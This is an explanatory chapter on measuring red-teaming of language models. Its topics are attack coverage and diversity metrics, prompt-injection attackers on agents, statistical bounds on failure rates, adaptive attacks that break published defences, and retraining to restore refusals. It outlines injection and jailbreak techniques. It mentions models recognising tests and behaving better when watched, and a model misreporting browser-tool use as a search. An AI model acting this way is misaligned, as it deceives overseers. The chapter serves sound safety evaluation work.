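An attack success rate measures how often a model failed, but not in how many different ways, so researchers also measure diversity and coverage. Diversity is how different the attacks are from one another, and a tester can calculate it from the attacks alone. Coverage is the share of a defined space that the attacks reach, so somebody has to define the space first, usually as a list of harms, techniques or both.

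A thousand paraphrases of one technique can score well on diversity if the wording varies enough, but they cover only that technique. The difference matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. *AutoPI* cites a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to forging the boundaries between conversation turns. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't use it enough.

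### Filled cells in a grid

The simplest measure of coverage uses a grid of harms and techniques, like the one that Rainbow Teaming searches. The tester counts the cells that contain at least one successful attack:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cells with at least one success}}{\text{all cells}}$$

Measured coverage depends heavily on the categories chosen for the grid. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) reports results on 314 categories of risk, while a system described below uses nine. An attacker could fill all nine and leave most of the 314 empty. Some tests also cover harms in much more detail than techniques. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, combined thousands of requests with only four families of attack.

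The easiest way to inflate coverage is to use fewer, larger cells. The judge's false positives also inflate it, as they do success rates over many attempts, because one mistake is enough to fill a cell. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies, a model that never fails will appear to have about 20 of 108 cells filled after 20 attempts per cell, and about 68 after 100.

Counting only successes also makes a coverage of zero ambiguous, because the model may have resisted attacks in every cell or the tester may not have tried any. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts as well as successes in each cell.

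### Distances and overlaps between texts

Diversity measures don't need a grid. Many of them start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $x_i$ is the embedding of attack *i*, scaled to length 1, the mean pairwise cosine distance between *n* attacks is

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - x_i^{\top}x_j\big).$$

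Identical texts have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones have a distance of about 1. The average distance can be inflated by the edits that RL-Hammer's attackers used to game their novelty bonus, such as changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text at the beginning. Attacks with different goals also look far apart even when they use the same trick, so *AutoPI* replaces the goal, names and account numbers with placeholders before calculating the distance.

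Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, checks how many of a text's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each attack in turn, uses all the others as references and averages the scores:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\, X \setminus \{x_i\}\big), \qquad \text{BLEU} = b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

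Here $x_i$ is the text, *X* is the whole set, $p_k$ is the share of the text's *k*-word sequences that the references contain, and *b* is a penalty for texts that are too short. A low score indicates a varied set, but swapping in synonyms alone lowers it. For example, "please summarise this article" and "kindly condense that report" have no words in common but are much the same request.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They then built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one of these components, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance, the most popular one, on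 all three components, and graph entropy did best overall. The test texts came from Wikipedia topics, so the ranking may not hold for attacks, which often differ in technique while sharing a topic.

Different measures of coverage can give conflicting results for the same attacks. When Zymet and colleagues set their bandit to favour success over exploration against a Mistral model, its successful attacks used 2,613 different harmful requests, compared with 2,408 for random combination. The bandit's attacks were more varied by that count, but they were also more similar to each other on average, at 0.336 compared with 0.271. The bandit had more than twice as many successes, so it could use more requests in total while repeating itself much more often.

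### The Vendi score

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) borrowed an idea from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, but if one of those species makes up nearly the whole forest, the number is close to one.

To apply this to attacks, the tester chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical texts and 0 for completely different ones. The similarities between all *n* attacks form a matrix *K*. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of *K/n* add up to 1 and behave like shares of a population, with each large one corresponding roughly to a group of similar attacks. The score is

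$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

which runs from 1, when all the attacks are the same, to *n*, when they are all completely different.

The table below shows the measures for imaginary sets of 1,000 attacks. In the first three rows, attacks of the same type are identical and attacks of different types are completely different. In the last two rows, all 1,000 attacks are paraphrases of one trick, and every pair is equally similar.

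| Set of 1,000 attacks | Types covered | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 500 attacks each | 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Eight types, 125 attacks each | 8 | 0.88 | 8.0 |
| Eight types, with 993 attacks of one type | 8 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| One type, paraphrases with similarity 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| One type, paraphrases with similarity 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 63 |

The first two rows illustrate an advantage that Friedman and Dieng claim for their score. Going from two types to eight multiplies the Vendi score by four, while the mean distance rises only from 0.50 to 0.88 and cannot go much above 1.

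But rare types barely affect the Vendi score. In the third row, seven of the eight types add little to the score, although each might be a serious weakness. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of ecological indices that differ in how much weight they give to rare species. A tester who cares about rare failures could choose an index that gives them more weight.

The result in the last row is worse, because a thousand paraphrases of one trick score 63. The small differences between every pair add up over a large set, so irrelevant padding that lowers the similarity from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the score almost tenfold. The score also depends on the size of the set, and large sets take so much computation that, according to *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, researchers often stop below 20,000 samples. Two Vendi scores are comparable only if they were calculated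 with the same number of attacks and the same similarity function.

### AutoPI and the techniques that succeeded

AutoPI, a prompt-injection attacker from November 2026, uses a fixed taxonomy called PIAtlas to search for attacks and measure coverage. PIAtlas sorts injections by how their text tries to influence the model, for instance by claiming authority or switching language. The attacker's goal and where the text is hidden don't affect the classification. The taxonomy has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Coverage at each level is the share of entries with at least one successful injection.

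In its fullest form, AutoPI attacks a scenario like this:

1. It tries a standard injection, called the seed.
2. An attacker model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques.
3. A judge explains why each failed injection didn't work, and the attacker model rewrites it up to three times using the same sub-technique.
4. The program stops at the first success, or after 529 attempts.

Another version skips the taxonomy and repeatedly reworks the seed. The researchers compared both versions with two other recent attackers: PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker with reinforcement learning. The tests used AgentDojo, a standard set of 949 scenarios for testing AI agents, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates below come from runs in which every attacker had the same computing budget,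 while the coverage figures come from runs in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had more.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, reworking the seed | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

The attacker that succeeded in the fewest scenarios covered the most techniques. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority, so a developer who trained a model on them would get many examples of one weakness and few of the others.

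However, coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, so the researchers also compared equal samples of 98. AutoPI's lead then fell from nine techniques to 2.5, with the full sweep covering 22.9 on average and PIMiner 20.4. PIMiner's injections usually combine several techniques, and each success counts towards all of them, even if only one made the injection succeed. This kind of coverage is therefore easy to inflate by packing many techniques into every injection.

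AutoPI's coverage scores may also be circular, because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy that it uses for scoring. To check this, *AutoPI* compares the attackers on measures that don't use the taxonomy. In the samples of 98, with one embedding model, AutoPI scored slightly higher than PIMiner on mean distance and level with it on the Vendi score. With another embedding model, PIMiner scored higher on both. AutoPI led with both models only after the researchers removed the scenarios that the seed alone could break. These results support a modest advantage in variety for AutoPI, mainly on the harder scenarios.

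The results on Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, are too sparse to support a comparison. The full sweep covered five of the six classes and the rival methods covered between one and four, which the researchers describe as an advantage of 25% to 400%. But the full sweep broke only six of 97 scenarios, and the seed alone broke four of those.

### AutoRedClaw's 108 pairings

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files that they reload in later sessions. Its grid of nine risk categories and 12 attack strategies has 108 pairings. Each test the system generates includes an ordinary task for the agent, an attack, and the files and web pages that both require.

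An agent can fail at two stages of an attack, so the researchers test each one separately. In an *inject* test, the agent starts with clean files, and the researchers check whether the attack makes it save malicious instructions in them. In a *trigger* test, the instructions are already there, and the researchers check whether they make the agent do something harmful.

Without guidance, the generator kept producing attacks from the same few pairings of risk and strategy. Li and colleagues therefore count the attacks collected for each pairing, and regularly tell the generator to favour pairings with few attacks and avoid patterns it has already used. Within the first 500 successes, the system had covered all nine risks and all 12 strategies, including more than 95 of the 108 pairings in the trigger tests (88%) and more than 65 in the inject tests (60%). The graph's label refers to generated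 samples, not successes, so these figures may be based on fewer than 500 successes.

If 500 successes fell at random on the 108 pairings, with each pairing equally likely, they would cover about 107 of them. The actual successes were more clustered than that in both kinds of test, and much more so in the inject tests, despite the instructions to spread out. Some pairings may be hard to exploit or may make little sense.

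A filled cell can also contain very little evidence. Li and colleagues then selected a fixed benchmark of 330 cases covering 100 pairings, or about three cases per pairing. That is enough to check that a type of attack is possible, but not to estimate how often it works or to tell whether a repair has made it succeed less often.

### Labels and moving taxonomies

Measuring coverage requires assigning each attack to a cell. When people did this by hand, they could label only a sample. Ganguli and colleagues tagged the types of harm in about 3% of their crowdworkers' attacks. Language models can now label every attack, but their mistakes affect coverage more than they would affect an average, because a single wrong label can make an empty cell count as covered.

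*AutoPI* had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful injection three times and accepted a label if at least two answers agreed on it. In a check against labels that one of the researchers had helped to settle, about 11% of the sub-technique labels in single answers were wrong, and about 13% of the correct ones were missing.

Suppose an attacker has 400 successes with two labels each, and 11% of the labels, or 88 of 800, are wrong. If those errors fell at random across 132 sub-techniques, they alone would make about 64 look covered. The real effect should be much smaller, since voting removes some errors and a model usually confuses techniques that resemble each other. But a sub-technique that counts as covered because of a single success is worth checking again, preferably by a person.

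Missing labels can also bias a comparison between attackers. The model provider's safety filter blocked some labelling requests, so the researchers had to leave out 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's in the main comparison. They left out at most three scenarios per run for the other attackers. PIMiner's true coverage may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

AutoPI's results suggest that it is unreliable to skip this step and label each attack with the technique that the attacker model was told to use. Only 73% of the successful injections from its sweep contained the requested sub-technique.

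Taxonomies also change as people discover new attacks. AutoPI's full sweep covered 78 of 132 sub-techniques, or 59%. If the next edition added 20 sub-techniques that none of these attacks used, coverage would fall to 51%. The taxonomy's level of detail affects coverage even more. The same attacks cover 59% of the sub-techniques, 91% of the techniques and 100% of the classes.

A developer who compares coverage between two releases should therefore keep the old attacks and relabel both the old and new sets with the same edition of the taxonomy, so that a change in the taxonomy doesn't look like a change in the model. The comparison is still imperfect, because nobody had the chance to try the new techniques on the old model.

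### Searching over kinds of request

A fixed taxonomy contains only the categories that somebody has thought of. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of ordinary requests that make a model break a principle it is supposed to follow, such as not being sexist.

A category is a short description in plain language, for example that the request is in Chinese and asks about family roles. One model, trained on 1.4 million public user requests, writes categories. Another writes realistic requests that fit them. The target answers, and a reward model scores how badly each answer breaks the principle. The score for a category *c* is the average over 16 requests:

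$$R(c) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} r(x_i, y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a request and $y_i$ is the target's answer. Averaging makes it harder for one strangely worded prompt to produce a high score, since most requests of that kind have to cause trouble.

The researchers tried two search methods. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes categories, but not the model that writes requests, so the requests stay natural. The second collects the requests that drew the worst answers and asks a strong language model what those requests have in common. It then tests requests that share only some of those features to find out which features matter, and repeats the process.

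With 102,400 requests per search, both methods found much worse categories than random sampling did. For the principle that a model should not advocate AI supremacy, the highest category score for a small Llama model was 11.7 with reinforcement learning, 10.9 with the second method and 2.9 with random sampling. These scores have no natural unit and can be compared only within one principle.

Some of the categories would be hard to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes when users asked for a short list of business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. A request's form can matter as well as its topic. Rahn and colleagues found that questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce talk of AI ruling humanity when they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list.

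Such findings are more useful to a developer than a single successful prompt, because real users are likely to send other requests of the same kind. A developer who knows how common that kind of request is can also begin to forecast how often the failure will occur.

Abstractive red-teaming doesn't measure coverage. Rahn and colleagues report the score of the worst category each search found, so a search gets no credit for finding others. There is also no obvious total to divide by, since people can describe requests in endless overlapping ways. A tester who wanted to measure coverage could sort the discovered categories into a fixed list afterwards, but this would bring back the limits of the list.

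### Estimating what remains unseen

Even with no complete list of attack types, a tester can estimate how likely the next success is to be something new. The method is known as Good–Turing estimation, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If a test has produced *N* successes, and $N_1$ of them belong to types that appeared exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next success is a new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

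With 1,000 successes, 40 of which belong to types seen once, the estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%.

This works because the 40 one-offs are the only successes whose type doesn't appear among the other 999. So 4% of the 1,000 successes would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest, and the next one should be new about as often.

If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 5.7%. The estimate also does not show how many types are missing. The 4% could belong to a single type the attacker happened to miss, or to hundreds that are each very rare.

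The estimate holds only if the next success comes from the same process as the first 1,000, meaning the same attacker, sampling method, target, judge and definition of a type. Results from Kwon and colleagues show how badly it can fail otherwise. Their ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker had about 939 successes of only three types. At most two types could have appeared just once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new type would be at most 2/939, or about 0.2%. That may well be correct for that attacker, but another attacker found 134 types against the same model.

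Many red-teaming programs also change how they sample as they run. AutoRedClaw favours combinations it has tried less often, and Zymet and colleagues' bandit never reuses a combination that worked. The number of one-offs then partly depends on these search rules, so the formula doesn't apply directly. A tester can avoid this by freezing the attacker at the end of the search and drawing a fresh, independent sample from it.

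Labelling errors can also inflate the estimate, because a mislabelled attack can easily look like a type seen once. If 10 of the 40 one-offs were really examples of common types, the correct estimate would be 3%. Defining types more finely also raises the estimate. If every small change in wording counted as a new type, all 1,000 successes would be one-offs and the estimate would be 100%.

A tester has to try a second attacker to find out what the first one is missing. In the AgentDojo comparison, AutoPI's full sweep succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, and its three rivals together succeeded with 28. Six techniques worked only for AutoPI and three only for the rivals, so the four attackers covered the whole list only when their results were combined.

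## What does a test that finds no failure show?

A test that finds no failures can still give an upper limit on how often a model fails, as long as the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will get in use. Good–Turing estimation can't help here because it works from the failures a tester has found.

Suppose that a share *p* of all requests would make the model fail. The chance that *n* independent random requests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes, and its probability drops to 5% when

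$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When *n* tests find no failure, 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a test of 10,000 requests finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. For a model that receives 100 million requests a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million requests without a failure, which is as many as the service receives in three days.

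Many public test sets have only a few hundred prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often an unsafe model would pass them by luck. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of such requests would show no failures only 0.5% of the time, but a model that fails on 0.1% would show none 59.4% of the time. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

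### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes that every request is an independent trial, but test prompts often come in families that share a template, and a model that resists one member of a family will probably resist the others. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, divides *n* by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the average family size and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts count as about 2,900 independent ones, which raises the bound to about 0.1%, or 100,000 failures a day.

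The judge also has to recognise failures. Medical researchers use the same 3/*n* rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking, when a trial reports none, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a judge catches only 60% of harmful replies, a clean test bounds the rate of failures the judge can catch at 3/*n*, so the bound on the rate of all failures is 3/(0.6*n*), or 5/*n*. In the example, that bound is 50,000 failures a day.

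The model must also behave in the test as it does in use. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified nearly all the conversations from some traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference might behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that.

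### Attack prompts are not a sample of use

Red-teaming deliberately breaks the assumption of random sampling, because an attacker chooses prompts that look likely to work. A clean result is more reassuring than one from a random sample only if no kind of ordinary request is riskier than the attacks. Rahn and colleagues found failures in requests that few people would think of as attacks, such as a question in Chinese that asked for an ordered list. If the failures are concentrated in requests that users often send but the test set leaves out, a clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

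Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

OpenAI has something closer to a random sample. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Where both methods applied, the simulation correctly predicted whether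 the misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time. The difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Forecasting the rate was harder. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, but it predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 messages, when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall.

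Even a perfect simulation would miss very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 500 times daily.

A search that finds many failures doesn't give a rate either, because it deliberately moves away from typical prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by defining the distribution of prompts mathematically and then narrowing it in steps. For example, their program might keep the worst tenth of a sample, generate more prompts that are at least as bad, and keep the worst tenth again. After three such steps, it has reached the worst one in 1,000, and the team can still tell how rare those prompts are. They used this method to estimate how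 often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But the prompts are artificial, and the estimates varied substantially with how the team generated the prompts, so the estimates don't predict rates in real use.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test does not show how close the model came to failing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the 313 StrongREJECT questions to Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. Most of the questions that looked safe at first therefore had a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

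Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful reply.
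2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the point where only one prompt in *n* scores higher.

Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the forecast for the worst of *n* prompts:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_{\text{worst}}(n) \approx e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}.$$

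The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. In practice, this means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is one half:

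| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-10 logarithm of the highest probability | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Highest probability | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 32% |

A tester with 1,000 prompts can measure the first two columns and forecast the others. If the tester had drawn only one reply to each prompt, they would probably have seen no failures, yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will cause a failure about a third of the time.

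Measuring a tiny probability by sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model writes an answer with probability *q* and the original would write it with probability *p*, each harmful answer counts as *p/q* of a failure. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The estimated failure rate for the original is then 0.02%. Sampling the altered model 500 times gives about 100 harmful answers, while 500 samples from the original would probably contain none.

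This method avoids the main difficulty with Unalignment, because the original model's probabilities determine how much each harmful answer counts. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling. But the tester needs access to those probabilities, and each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a question. Innocent rewordings sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

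### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The team used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

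The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude when a normal curve was fitted to all the scores. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

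These large ratios mostly concern tiny probabilities, because the team was forecasting how likely the model was to write one particular sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, they checked whether replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku contained a key piece of information in any wording, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the team also correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

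A forecast can be wrong because the line bends beyond the test data, or because the test set contains no examples of some rare, risky kind of prompt. If that kind makes up one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it 99% of the time, but a service with 100 million daily requests will get about 1,000 such prompts a day. The riskiest prompts in the test then differ in kind from the riskiest in use, and measuring the test prompts' probabilities more precisely doesn't help.

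In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found large errors of this sort on real prompts. They took toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models they tried. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolated about 1,000-fold, and going from 1,000 test prompts to a single day's 100 million requests would require a 100,000-fold extrapolation.

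To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model itself until its riskiest scores lie closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple grid world.

### An attacker who adapts

Both the 3/*n* bound and the extreme-value forecast assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but an attacker has no reason to draw from that source. Suppose that only one prompt in a billion gets past the model's guardrails. The average failure rate is tiny, and a random test will almost certainly miss that prompt. But an attacker who finds it can send it again and succeed every time, so a bound on the average failure rate does not limit how often an attacker succeeds.

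Attackers can also study a defence after its developer has finished testing it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one defence, the attack success rate on the same set of tasks was 2% with a fixed collection of attacks and 96% with adaptive attacks.

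A defence that withstands a strong automated attack may still be breakable. On a selection of the tasks, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people in a contest with over 500 participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can't prove a defence robust and can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They tested whether the defences could be broken at all, so their results don't show how much more time and money each one makes an attacker spend. A breakable defence may still be worth having if it makes attacks slow and expensive.

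A tester can apply the statistics to whole attack campaigns, but the upper bound is then much higher. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial rather than 100. Suppose that ten testers work independently and each sends 1,000 prompts without success. Counting prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the chance that the next prompt succeeds. Counting campaigns gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds, and only for attackers with similar skills, methods and budgets.

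How reassuring a failed campaign should be depends on how much more likely it was to fail against a sound model than a weak one. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be weak or sound. If the campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of sound ones, its failure lowers the probability that this model is weak from 50% to 10%. If it breaks 90% of weak models and 85% of sound ones, the probability falls only to 40%. The fixed attacks on the published defences had the opposite flaw of rarely succeeding even against weak defences, so their failure was little evidence that a defence was sound. Developers can check for this by running the same attack on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that they often build such models but almost never report how well the attack worked on them.

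### A cautious estimate from changed weights

Engineers often test a structure under heavier loads than they expect it to carry. Che and colleagues similarly used fine-tuning to get a pessimistic estimate of what hazardous biology knowledge future prompts might recover from models trained to forget it.

They used eight erasure methods, saved eight versions of the model from each, and added one published model, for a total of 65. They ran five prompt-based attacks and six forms of tampering against each model. Two forms of tampering disturbed the model's internal activity, one removed some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, one of them on harmless text.

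On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two harmful fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt-based attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that the researchers working on the defences could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Milder tampering was better for predicting which models would be more vulnerable. Fine-tuning on harmless text and removing weights both tended to recover more knowledge from models that were weaker against prompts. The institute's attack showed the same relationship, but more weakly. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst prompt-based result from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four attacks were prompt-based, and modestly higher, at 0.83, when they could include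 tampering.

The team repeated the comparison on nine Llama models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

These results suggest that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate in most of the cases tested, but they don't prove that it gives an upper bound. The institute's attack beat it on five models. On the original Llama model, before any erasure, the best prompt-based attack raised the score on the biology questions to 75%, slightly above the 71% reached by the best tampering attack. The 65 models also provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would, because most are successive versions from eight training runs on the same Llama model.

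There is also no mathematical guarantee that a small amount of fine-tuning will recover more than every possible prompt. With unlimited training, a tester could teach a model almost anything, so the result would be a safe upper bound, but the tester would learn nothing about that particular model. Limiting the training to a few steps makes the estimate informative, but then a clever prompt might recover more. The tester might also choose poor training settings and underestimate what those few steps could recover.

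A developer can be much more confident in a model that still can't supply dangerous information after several serious attempts at fine-tuning than in one that has only resisted prompts. The model may still have the information, since some of the abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues hid in their models did not fully return after fine-tuning. Tests that use fine-tuning can also greatly overestimate a tendency, such as advising customers to commit fraud, because the fine-tuning may create the behaviour. A random sample of real requests is a better guide to how often ordinary users will meet that behaviour, if it is common enough to appear in the sample.

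## What can be repaired once a failure is found?

Suppose a red-teaming program finds a role-play prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The narrowest repair is to block that one prompt, for example with a filter that catches its wording. A broader repair is to train the model to refuse harmful requests in any role-play. The deepest is to remove the relevant chemistry knowledge from the model, so that no prompt can elicit it.

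An attacker can get around the narrow repair by rewording the prompt. Removing the knowledge also protects against attacks nobody has found yet, but it is much harder and may make the model worse at some legitimate chemistry.

### From attacks to training data

Most repairs target a class of attack. The developer pairs each successful attack with the reply the model should have given and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. The right reply might be a refusal or, for a prompt injection, the finished task. The developer can also use reinforcement learning, as in GPT-Red's self-play.

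Testing a repaired model on attacks randomly held out from training makes the repair look better than it is. Suppose the program found 1,000 successful attacks, of which 900 use role-play and 100 translate the request into another language. The developer trains on 800 and tests on the other 200, about 180 of which use role-play. If training fixes role-play completely and does nothing about translation, the attack success rate on the test falls from 100% to about 10%, even though translation attacks still succeed every time.

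Even the 100% is misleading, because the program kept any attack that worked when it tried it, and many attacks work only sometimes. If each one works 30% of the time, about 30% would succeed when rerun on the *unrepaired* model. That drop would look like a large improvement although the model hasn't changed.

A sound retest therefore looks something like this:

1. Before training, set aside whole classes of attack and whole subject areas, as OpenAI did when it kept agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's training on GPT-Red's attacks.
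2. Run the original model and the repaired one on the same test.
3. Attack the repaired model with a fresh attacker that supplied none of the training data and can adapt to the model's replies.
4. Count refusals of legitimate requests, especially ones that look dangerous. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.
5. Use the final test once. A developer who keeps adjusting the repair until the score looks good is in effect training on the test.

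### Restoring refusals to a Gemma model

Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, ran a small experiment that followed some of these rules. They started from a copy of Gemma 4 12B whose refusals someone had removed by editing its weights. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol a server with one GPU and had it make the model safe again. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote example conversations, fine-tuned the model on them and scored the result on 338 development questions. Each new attempt began from the same modified model. The winning version, trained on 1,098 different conversations, then faced 337 questions that the agent had not used. Another model graded each reply three times:

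| | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 26 of 663 grades (3.9%) | 470 (70.9%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 8 of 348 grades (2.3%) | 0 | 25 (7.2%) |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than the official one, but it refused three times as many harmless requests. Skye and Eam's combined safety score, 93.3 for the repaired model and 79.5 for the official one, obscures this increase in refusals. They had ruled out any version that raised harmless refusals by more than five percentage points. The repaired model stayed within that limit on the development questions but exceeded it on the new ones. However, the 348 grades come from only 116 questions, so it exceeded the limit by just two or three questions, which could easily be chance.

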